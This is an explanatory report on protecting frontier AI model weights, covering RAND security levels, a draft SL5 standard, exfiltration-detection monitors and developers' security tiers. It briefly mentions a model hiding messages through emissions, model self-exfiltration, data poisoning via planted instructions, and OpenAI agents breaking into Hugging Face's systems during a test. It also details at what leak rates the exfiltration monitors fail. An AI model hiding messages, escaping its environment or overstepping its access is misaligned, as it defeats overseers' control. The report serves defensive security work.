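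TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of signals that leak from electronic equipment. The draft requires shielding around the Red Zone and further shielding around racks that process covered models. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues worry that spies with antennas could pick up these signals, and that an advanced AI model might vary its machine's emissions to send a hidden message. They haven't decided whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

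The chip requirements build on confidential computing at SL4. Accelerators must also encrypt everything they send each other and check each other's identity before exchanging data. Tamper protection must cover the cores that do the arithmetic, where data has to be unencrypted, and may erase the data if someone attacks the chip.

The accelerators accept their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls them, only if the manufacturer has signed it. This protects them from someone who has taken over the server, but it gives the manufacturer a great deal of power. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who altered the chip during production could bypass every other defence. The draft asks developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Sampling can show that the chip's design works as promised, but it is a poor way to find a few sabotaged chips.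 If ten chips in a delivery of 100,000 were altered, testing a random 1% would find at least one of them less than 10% of the time, even if the tests were perfect. The draft also calls for methods such as X-ray inspection of critical hardware before first use.

### Five tiers of staff

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access it involves. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's questionnaire for background investigations. The top two levels also require interviews with applicants and their referees.

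Staff obligations grow with each tier. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 staff must also give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Screening is repeated every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. At least two people, including a SenL-5 custodian, must approve any operation on the weights.

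The March draft's vetting tiers fit poorly with its building rules. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, yet every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be in one. Taken literally, these rules would require an ordinary researcher to have either the top tier of vetting or a custodian as an escort all day. A developer with 300 researchers on the network would have to put most of them in a tier intended for a few custodians. The later wording in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* ties vetting to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves instead, which would solve much of the problem if the entry rule changed in the same way.

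### Suppliers and incoming data

For hardware suppliers, the draft mostly follows NIST SP 800-161, the US government's guide to supply-chain security. The developer keeps a list of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, assesses them continuously, and passes its security requirements down to their subcontractors. It should avoid depending on a single source where it can, but few companies make advanced accelerators, so the draft lets developers use other safeguards where the market offers no real choice.

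The draft also addresses the risk that someone could tamper with the data a model takes in. An attacker who can't steal a model might plant text on the internet that makes the model misbehave after training, or hide instructions in a document that a model will read later. The developer therefore holds all outside data in a separate staging area until automatic tools have screened it. People review anything suspicious, or at least a sample of it. The developer also records which version of the screening tools checked each item, so it can recheck the data when the tools improve.

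Reviewing everything the tools flag would take many people. If they flagged just 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token training set, reviewers would face about 750 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 25 years of full-time reading. The bigger problem is material the tools miss. Thiergart and colleagues say that no current method reliably detects such attacks by a sophisticated adversary, and that this part of the standard depends on research breakthroughs that may not come.

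### The government rules behind the top three levels

RAND and the Task Force both borrow heavily from rules that the US government wrote to protect its own information.

| Level | Rule | Normal use | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information | Access limits, logging, training, incident response and other basic controls |
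| SL3, as a later step | CMMC 2.0 Level 3 | Defence contractors likely to face advanced attackers | The controls above, plus stronger ones and a government assessment |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data | A detailed set of controls, formal assessment and continuous monitoring |
| SL5 | Top Secret/SCI protection | The most sensitive intelligence | Cleared staff with a need to know, special facilities and separate networks |
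| SL5 | ICD 705 | Building and running SCIFs, the facilities where people handle such intelligence | Sealed construction, soundproofing, entry controls, and guards who respond to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes |
| SL5 | TEMPEST rules and NSA 94-106 | Equipment and rooms that could leak secrets through emissions | Radio shielding and filtered power |
| SL5 | CNSSI 7003 | Cables that carry unencrypted secrets | Hardened pipes and alarms |
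| SL5 | Impact Level 6 | Cloud services that handle Secret information for the US Department of Defense | FedRAMP High plus further controls for classified systems |

RAND wants developers to adopt the protections but doesn't require formal certification or accreditation. At SL4, a company can follow FedRAMP High without applying for certification, and at SL5 it doesn't need the government to accredit its Top Secret-style facilities.

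RAND's version of SL5 asks for protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI. The Task Force's version starts from Impact Level 6, which *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as a standard for Secret information, one grade lower. The Task Force then adds facility rules written for SCI and measures, such as Weight Enclaves, that have no direct government model. The result could be as strict as RAND's version, but a developer can't assume so just because a cloud provider meets Impact Level 6.

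The draft is stricter in some places than the rules it borrows. A normal SCIF needs protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, while the draft requires them for all traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. But the draft accepts commercial encryption devices between sites, because only the government and its contractors can get the stronger NSA-certified ones. It leaves open whether the commercial devices are good enough.

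### Clearances a company cannot grant

The staffing rules are the hardest to copy. RAND explains in separate work on personnel vetting that a person can get a US security clearance only if a government agency sponsors them and their official duties require classified information. A developer's weights are not normally classified, so looking after them is not enough to qualify someone for a clearance.

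The developer can copy the form and the interviews, but it can use only sources that are legally open to private employers. It can't, for example, search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. The government also uses fewer categories than the draft. eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* sets out three levels for national security jobs, based on how much damage the holder could do. The draft's five tiers can match access to jobs more finely, but they don't supply the missing information about the people in those jobs.

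Thiergart and colleagues call their tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but acknowledge that this may not be enough against the attacker they describe. The June wording adds two paths. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff, which gives the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. The other is the SenL system, which developers can run themselves, though it would benefit greatly from information the government holds. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't settled how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring employers can do under California and Illinois privacy laws. Both gaps are serious for San Francisco companies with staff from all over the world.

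### Secret systems and public products

Classified networks serve a limited group of cleared users, whereas AI companies sell access to the public. The draft avoids this conflict by limiting the SL5 Network to development, training and internal use, with nothing that outsiders can reach. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of the value of the most valuable models to come from research inside the company, which would make it less costly to keep them off the market.

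That may be right for a developer that has fully automated its research, but it doesn't cover the period before then. If a company sells access to a model that also does much of the company's research, a copy of the weights must run outside the air gap, and a thief will target that copy. The draft's measures can't protect such a model. RAND's sealed modules could, at least in principle, but they still need to be built.

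### Agencies that followed these rules and still lost secrets

Strict government rules have not stopped determined insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) lists insiders who had access to highly classified information, including Harold Martin, an IT specialist at a defence contractor, and Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who was spying for Cuba. Both had government security clearances, which private vetting can only imitate, so a developer shouldn't rely on vetting as its main defence.

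Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, whereas Montes memorised documents at work and typed them up at home. Limits on outgoing data and a ban on working alone would therefore obstruct a weight thief more than they would have obstructed her. They would do much less to protect the research ideas that the draft also covers, since an employee can remember those.

Air gaps have failed too. RAND cites a review by the security company ESET of 15 years of state efforts to cross them, as well as press reports on Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. One report said a Dutch mole had helped, and another said the malware had entered through hacked suppliers. Stuxnet is a better warning about sabotage than about theft, because the attackers only had to get a small program in, whereas a thief has to get a very large file out. The draft has strong measures against theft, but its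 defence against sabotage depends partly on data screening that doesn't yet work reliably.

These cases show that a patient state can defeat a system that meets demanding standards, which is consistent with RAND's cautious definition of SL5. They can't show how often the rules fail, because the record leaves out undetected spies and people the rules deterred.

The government also has outsiders check its secret facilities, but under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the Red Zones. That person works for the company that would have to pay for repairs or delay a project if a building failed certification. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private certification provides meaningful assurance at all.

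### What would need a government

Closing several of these gaps depends on the government. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposed a national programme to develop the hardware, software, personnel measures and facilities needed for SL5, so that the United States could use it if it became strategically important. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

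The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important project, above any technical defence. They also prioritised sharing classified threat intelligence with developers, adapting personnel vetting to AI work, and paying for measures that no company could justify commercially. Unlike the rest of SL5, a threat of retaliation could make a state less willing to attack even if its chance of success stayed the same.

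Building a working system would do more to answer some of the open questions than writing a new policy. MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, says in *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* that Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. The work includes testing air gaps and developing "AI705". The name suggests a version of ICD 705 for AI, which the March draft said might be necessary because the existing rules were not written for data centres full of accelerators.

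## Protecting every copy in training, storage and public service

A frontier developer has many copies of its weights to protect. The chips that train a model hold one, storage systems hold earlier versions, researchers experiment on others, and large numbers of servers run the model for customers. RAND considered five environments when it drew up its benchmarks. The environments differ in which people and programs have access and in which security measure is hardest to apply.

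| Environment | Who or what can reach the weights | Hardest measure to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The training software, its engineers and the data centre's technicians | Limiting output, because the software has to read and save the whole model |
| Research on trained models | Researchers and the tools they write | Restricted interfaces, because many tools need full access |
| Internal use | Operations staff; other employees and AI agents get only answers | Keeping track of unreleased variants |
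| Public service | Operations staff and possibly a cloud provider's staff; customers get answers and sometimes fine-tuning | Limiting output, because customers are paying for it |
| On-premises use, where another organisation runs the model | That organisation's staff | Nearly all of them, because the developer controls neither the machines nor the people |

A thief needs to steal only one copy of a model. Suppose four copies each have a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and a fifth, on a badly run server, has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 26%. Making the first four perfectly safe would lower that only to 20%, while making the fifth as secure as the others would lower it to about 10%. A developer that claims a security level for a model therefore has to meet that level everywhere it keeps or runs the model.

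### Training and checkpoints

A two-terabyte model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split it into pieces, called shards, and spread them over many chips. This offers little protection against theft. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parts for each token. Each checkpoint saved during training also contains the full set of weights.

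Developers save checkpoints during training so that a run can resume after a chip fails instead of starting again. A 100-day run that saves one every three hours produces 800. Each contains a complete model, and those from the last days of training are almost as useful to a thief as the final version. A checkpoint from before safety training may even be more convenient, because that model never learned to refuse requests. Deleting old checkpoints is the easiest way to protect them, though researchers may want to keep some for study.

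Under RAND's example output cap for SL4, sending a single checkpoint out of the protected setup would use up 20 years' allowance, so checkpoints have to be stored inside the same boundary as the training chips. This is possible because RAND allows a protected setup to be a whole data centre, but a backup in another city needs the same approvals as any other full copy.

### Training in more than one building

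The draft SL5 standard says Weight Enclaves can't span sites or share a network link. This rule conflicts with distributed training, which developers may want because few sites can supply enough electricity for all their chips.

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips work on different text and then combine their gradients, the corrections each group has calculated, before the next step. A full set of gradients has one number for every weight, so the gradients for a two-terabyte model also take up about two terabytes. A run that takes a step every ten seconds combines gradients 8,640 times a day, while a courier carrying encrypted drives between two buildings might manage one exchange a day.

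Thiergart and colleagues speculate that developers could, for example, use daily deliveries of physical media for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Each site could work alone for a day and then exchange gradients with the others. The sites' versions of the model would diverge between deliveries, which might make the training less effective.

RAND's SL5 benchmark would rule out exchanging gradients on drives, because one exchange of two terabytes would use up 40 months of its 50-gigabyte monthly allowance. The draft standard instead relies on encryption and physical safeguards for the drives. Those safeguards have to be very good, because any drive that can hold the gradients could also hold a copy of the weights.

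Training in a single building wouldn't require all the staff to live nearby, because the draft lets the outer SL5 Network reach offices in other cities. This matters for recruitment, since Thiergart said in 2025 that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to be near a data centre.

### Internal variants

Developers also make versions of their models that they never intend to sell. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists several kinds:

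- models without safeguards, which staff use for safety tests
- "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour
- models with extra training in a field such as biology, to find out how dangerous a determined user could make them
- models built for internal work, such as AI research or monitoring other models

Some of these internal variants would be more useful to a thief than the product. They are also easy to overlook, because a variant made for one small experiment may never be evaluated and assigned a security level. The essay recommends a full inventory of internal models and an automatic first check of each one, covering its abilities, its access to company systems, how it differs from the original, and what a thief could do with it.

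Anthropic published an inventory of this kind in its February 2026 risk report, but the essay notes that the inventory seems to group variants under the original model's name. If so, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards would appear under the same heading as the public version, even though it might need stronger protection.

### Rented data centres and customers' machines

Developers often run their models on other companies' machines. Anthropic, for example, uses data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each provider adds administrators, technicians, contractors, login systems and hardware suppliers, and a serious failure at any one provider could expose the weights. RAND cites a 2023 *Wired* article about a flaw that gave Chinese spies a key to Microsoft's cloud. Providers also use different chips, so a developer may have to secure several versions of the software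 that runs its model.

Large cloud companies have strong security teams, and RAND considers their standard services an advantage at the lower levels. From SL3 upwards, a developer needs special arrangements from every provider, such as machines not shared with other customers. RAND's SL3 benchmark is unclear about what providers may do. One line bars third-party services from the weights, but another allows suppliers with potential access to them, provided their security matches the developer's.

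Serving customers from data centres in many countries adds another risk. RAND's warning about a company's own government then applies to the government of every country where the developer has servers, so the developer has to consider what each one could force a local data centre to do.

Anthropic's 2025 safety policy required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's data centre with different safeguards. Critics dispute whether that standard covers the partner's own staff. Anthropic designed the protections it announced in May 2025 to stop non-state attackers, so they do not guarantee that a copy in any data centre would be safe from a state attack.

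A developer that owns its data centre no longer relies on a cloud provider, but must do the provider's work itself. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. It said both mattered more as it built its own data centres and made more use of "bare-metal" machines, which come without a cloud provider's usual software. The roadmap describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". However, its target for July 2027 is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, which could leave some weak links in place.

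On-premises copies are the hardest to protect, as Mistral found when a customer's employee leaked its Miqu model. RAND says third parties may never have access to the weights at SL4, which seems to rule out on-premises use unless the hardware stops the customer from reading them. At SL5, RAND expects developers to deliver such copies only in the sealed modules, which engineers have not yet built.

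### Why a bandwidth cap cannot protect a public service

A fleet of servers that writes one million tokens a second sends out about 2 megabytes a second, or 173 gigabytes a day, if each token is sent as a number of about two bytes instead of as ordinary text, which takes about four. If outgoing data were capped at that rate, an attacker could still take a two-terabyte model in under 12 days, or a four-bit copy in about three. Compressing the text to 9% of its ordinary size would allow a lower cap and lengthen these times to about 64 and 16 days.

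A thief can avoid causing a noticeable outage by leaving customers with readable answers and hiding data in the choice of words, a technique called steganography. A model usually has several plausible next words, so an intruder who controls the choice can use it to carry a message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers two simple filters, one for suspicious patterns such as long strings of numbers and one for improbable text, but a capable attacker can evade both.

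Spreading the service over many machines doesn't protect the weights if one intruder controls them all. In the paper's example, 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the model, and the theft could be complete before anyone has time to respond.

### Checking that answers are genuine

A developer can look for hidden data by recalculating the answers. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number decides which one it uses. Computers generate such numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same weights, prompt and seed should always produce the same answer. The check works like this:

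1. The server answers a customer using a seed fixed in advance.
2. It passes the prompt and the answer to a separate verification server, which runs on isolated hardware and software.
3. The verification server runs the same model and works out which token the seed prescribes at each position.
4. It flags tokens that differ from the prescribed ones by more than normal variation would explain.

The verification server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating them one by one. Cryptographic proofs could also show that an answer is genuine without running the model again, but for a model the size of Llama 2, creating a proof takes hundreds or thousands of seconds per token.

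The main difficulty is that uncompromised servers don't always reproduce the same answer. Tiny rounding differences between machines can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. The detector has to tolerate these differences, so a thief can hide data in them. In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the detector still limited the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of traffic a day, that would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

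The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the lower figure applies to each token, a fleet generating a million tokens a second would still produce 100 false alarms a second.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, deal with this by combining weak evidence from many responses. Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each response, it multiplies the score by

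1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ, chosen from earlier responses, sets how strongly the monitor reacts. On honest traffic the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score rarely grows much. The monitor averages seven such scores, each using a different definition of "suspicious", and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and machines stay similar to those used for calibration.

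The team tested the monitor on four models. Between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so a simple count would have been nearly useless. When the simulated attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every attack, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. A simple alarm based on the earlier paper's rules missed all these attacks and went off on all the honest traffic.

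An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. Within 250 responses, the monitor always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token on one model but never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token on another. At 0.030 bits per token, the fleet of a million tokens a second would leak about 3.8 kilobytes a second. A thief would need about 17 years to take the two-terabyte model, four years for a four-bit copy and one year for a one-bit copy. A real fleet produces 250 responses in a fraction of a second, so longer monitoring might detect the leak, but only if the leak raises the mismatch rate above the monitor's estimate for honest traffic.

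Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such slow leaks could still carry small secrets. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 responses. If the compromised server could read the key, a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights from a poorly guarded backup could then decrypt it.

The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must also protect, and the check fails if the intruder also controls that server. By October 2026, Anthropic was running a prototype on its production service to check that answers came from a specific set of weights. It had also begun to cryptographically sign all its internal token traffic, which exposed one extremely rare and harmless fault. The company gives no detection rates.

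### Different levels for different models

In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could run a model for users under SL5. The draft standard excludes public services, so a company that adopts it has to protect its products at some lower level.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a similar approach called "differential security". Internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model would get stronger protection, at least enough to stop ordinary state operations. The company could also test new controls on these models before extending them to everything else. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a version for models that customers use, in which the most capable model has the strictest output limit and a weaker model outside writes the full answers.

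Output limits are much more practical for an internal model with few users. If employees need only 1,000 tokens a second, a thief using all of that traffic would take 32 years to copy two terabytes. Automated research would remove this advantage, because the 10,000 automated researchers in the SL5 example would produce a million tokens a second, as many as the public fleet.

The compromise also becomes weaker once a company releases the model. If it does so after three months, the stronger protection covers the weights for only three months. After release, guarding a variant without safeguards achieves little, because a thief can steal the public model from a less secure server and cheaply train away its refusals. Differential security is most useful while a model is more capable than anything on sale.

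OpenAI's current safety framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach, or are likely to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never releases them. According to the essay, this requirement could miss models just below that level and variants that nobody evaluates.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments, without the corresponding physical security, to measure how much isolation would slow its work. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

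## Developers' own security tiers and how they compare with the RAND levels

RAND's levels rate a system by the attackers it could stop, but they don't specify which models need which level. Developers address this in their safety frameworks. In each framework, the developer lists abilities that would make a model dangerous in the wrong hands and commits to stronger security for any model that has them. Google DeepMind states this commitment using RAND's levels. Most other developers use their own terms, so an outsider has to work out the nearest RAND level.

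### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic named its tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level combined a security standard to guard against theft of the weights with a deployment standard to guard against misuse by customers. ASL-2 security was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, which is close to RAND's wording for SL2.

ASL-3 applied to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated it for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed this threshold but could no longer rule it out. Two months earlier, it had split its threshold for AI research in two. A model that could fully automate entry-level research work required ASL-3 security, and one that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4, which was meant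 to stop state attackers.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed the attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop from stealing model weights, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded states that target the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what these excluded attackers could already do.

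The ASL-3 label covered more in 2023, when Anthropic promised that even a state could not steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense. The original policy also covered "containment", which included preventing a model from copying itself out (self-exfiltration) as well as preventing theft. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an analysis of the October 2024 revision, the new version covered only security, though the old one had not really addressed self-exfiltration at ASL-3 either.

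Many of the controls that Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in October 2024 resemble RAND's SL3 measures:

- research tools that give no direct access to the weights
- temporary access in place of standing access, with a hardware key, a written justification and a colleague's approval
- approval by more than one person, and compulsory code review, for production code
- fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone touches them
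- outside testers who simulate insider threats and attacks through software suppliers

Anthropic called these plans non-binding and withheld sensitive details. The plans describe the kind of system it had in mind but omit the numbers needed to check it against RAND's benchmark, such as how many people could copy the weights.

### How a footnote changed the tier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote about insiders in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats ASL-3 had to stop. Under version 2.2 (2025), ASL-3 no longer had to stop any "sophisticated" insider or any insider working for a state.

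Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. The term covered anyone who had persistent access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. The change affects four hypothetical employees as follows.

| Employee who tries to steal the weights | ASL-3 in March 2025 | ASL-3 from 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter with a grievance and no route to the weights | Covered | Covered |
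| A researcher with a grievance who can request temporary access | Covered | Excluded |
| A recruiter whom a foreign state has bribed | Covered, unless highly sophisticated | Excluded |
| A researcher whom a foreign state has trained and placed | Excluded | Excluded |

The second row matters most because that researcher is the kind of insider best placed to steal a model. If Anthropic gave access to hundreds of people, as Nevo said even the most careful labs did, the footnote excluded hundreds of its own staff from the standard's scope. Replacing standing access with temporary access would not have changed this, because the footnote excluded anyone who could request access.

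Anthropic described the change as a minor revision. It may have altered few controls in practice, because the standard still covered criminal gangs, which can take over a researcher's account. Anthropic still needed approvals and alarms that would catch a hijacked account, and these would also hinder the real account holder. But the company no longer had to show that these controls would work against an insider who knows the system, has colleagues' trust and can give a plausible reason for a request.

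By RAND's definitions, the revision significantly weakened ASL-3, from a standard closest to SL3 to one somewhere between SL2 and SL3. The revised standard leaves out the insiders with the most access, so it falls short of SL3 however well it keeps out criminals.

### What became of Anthropic's security commitments

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. The policy now separates the safety measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from those it plans to take by itself. In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic argued that some safeguards for very capable models might be impossible without collective action. It gave SL5 as an example because RAND doubted that a company could reach it alone.

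Anthropic moved its own security plans into its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are easier to change than the old requirements. It grades its own progress on those goals. An April update clarified that Anthropic can still pause development when the policy doesn't require it, as any company can without a policy.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as its models were approaching one of the old thresholds. On 10 February, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the higher threshold would have needed security against states. The new policy has no equivalent requirement that Anthropic must meet on its own before it continues.

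Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still mentions the ASL labels, but in the contents of versions 3.0 and 3.4 (the 8 July edition) they appear only in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". Anthropic was still using the labels in February, when its *Risk Report* (2026) placed Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 protections, including controls against weight theft, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The report's summary presents those protections as a response to the risk of chemical and biological weapons. For the risk of automated research, it lists only monitoring of the models' abilities and goals.

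Since the 2024 revision, Anthropic's documents have again discussed self-exfiltration. The February report examines it as one way a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking a model's harmful actions.

Outside scrutiny has increased, but it applies to Anthropic's risk reports rather than to a security tier. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of a report and must approve the reviewers. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, and since February they have also been able to ask about them informally. The published reports have gaps, including an entire appendix that Anthropic redacted in February. A reviewer could find the company's overall argument convincing without certifying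 that its security meets SL3 or any other level.

### OpenAI's High and Critical tiers

OpenAI bases its security tiers on a model's abilities in three areas. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, defines the tiers as follows.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a biological threat without human intervention |
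| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

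OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" while it is developing a High model. If the danger is biological, chemical or cyber, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. For self-improvement, security is the only safeguard OpenAI lists at High. Refusing customers' requests would do little to reduce that risk, because the main user of such a model is OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's required controls include encryption, network separation, need-based access, multifactor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring, regular outside audits, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. The list refers to "external and internal adversaries" without specifying a class of attacker. It also cites several established standards, including FedRAMP, but doesn't specify a FedRAMP level. RAND uses the strictest level, FedRAMP High, at SL4, so the FedRAMP reference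 alone gives little indication of OpenAI's target.

Most of these controls fit SL2. Approval by several people belongs to SL3, but the list doesn't include SL3's restricted interfaces for researchers or its limit of 20 people who can copy the weights. OpenAI "may require" extra approval for access to a High model. The list's status is also slightly unclear, because OpenAI says it "will require" these practices but introduces the appendix containing them as a set of illustrative examples.

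OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, describes somewhat stronger protection for unreleased weights. OpenAI requires several people to approve access to them, limits the rate of requests through the interface, and by default restricts outgoing connections from the software that runs models. It also screens employees and contractors and monitors for unusual behaviour. These measures are closer to SL3, but OpenAI gives no figures and lists the same measures for all three of its risk tiers.

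*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, recommended that OpenAI discuss which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic had done. It also suggested stronger principles, such as making it very hard even for staff to download the weights. Such statements would have made the High tier much easier to compare with RAND's levels.

At the Critical level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not list those controls itself. The rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised isolated test environments, restricted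 network access, and better protection and encryption for the weights. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a route to the internet. This resembles RAND's call for independent layers, though RAND applies it to every route to the weights. OpenAI now required its strictest security for work with Astra and said it would extend the framework.

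OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. To protect the weights, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints. Much of the other work was designed to keep a capable model from getting out, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Isolation also hinders a thief trying to send weights out, but OpenAI's August and September posts do not specify what class of thief the new controls should defeat. Without that information or a full list of measures, outsiders cannot place the Critical tier on RAND's scale.

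OpenAI's leaders decide whether safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and can act without it. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside auditors check whether security controls comply with the standards OpenAI has chosen, not whether those standards are enough for a High or Critical model.

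OpenAI can also reduce a tier's requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. Like Anthropic's footnote, this clause allows a tier's requirements to change while its name stays the same, but it requires OpenAI to announce the change publicly.

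### Google DeepMind's use of the RAND scale

Google DeepMind has the most direct link to RAND. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", abilities at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and recommends a RAND security level for each. In the version of September 2025, the recommendations were:

- SL2 for a model that gives significant help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, or that could manipulate people on a large and harmful scale
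- SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development beyond its historical rate
- SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost

Google uses RAND's labels, so its tiers also use RAND's classes of attacker. Google's minimum for a model that could help build a biological weapon is SL2, which does not cover crime syndicates or insiders. Anthropic and xAI both chose to defend against organised criminals at a comparable stage.

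Google asks for security "generally aligned" with each RAND level, which could mean stopping the same attackers, adopting most of the same measures, or both. The February 2025 version of its framework also presented the levels as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google's own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same. Google's internal safety councils review the response when a model approaches a critical level, but the framework does not require anyone outside the company to confirm that Google has met the recommended security level.

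### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) comes close to RAND's wording without using its labels. High-risk models must be protected against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is nearly RAND's definition of SL3. For critical risk, Microsoft said that security practices still had to mature, and it expected requirements to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. In RAND's levels, hardware limits on outgoing data first appear at SL4.

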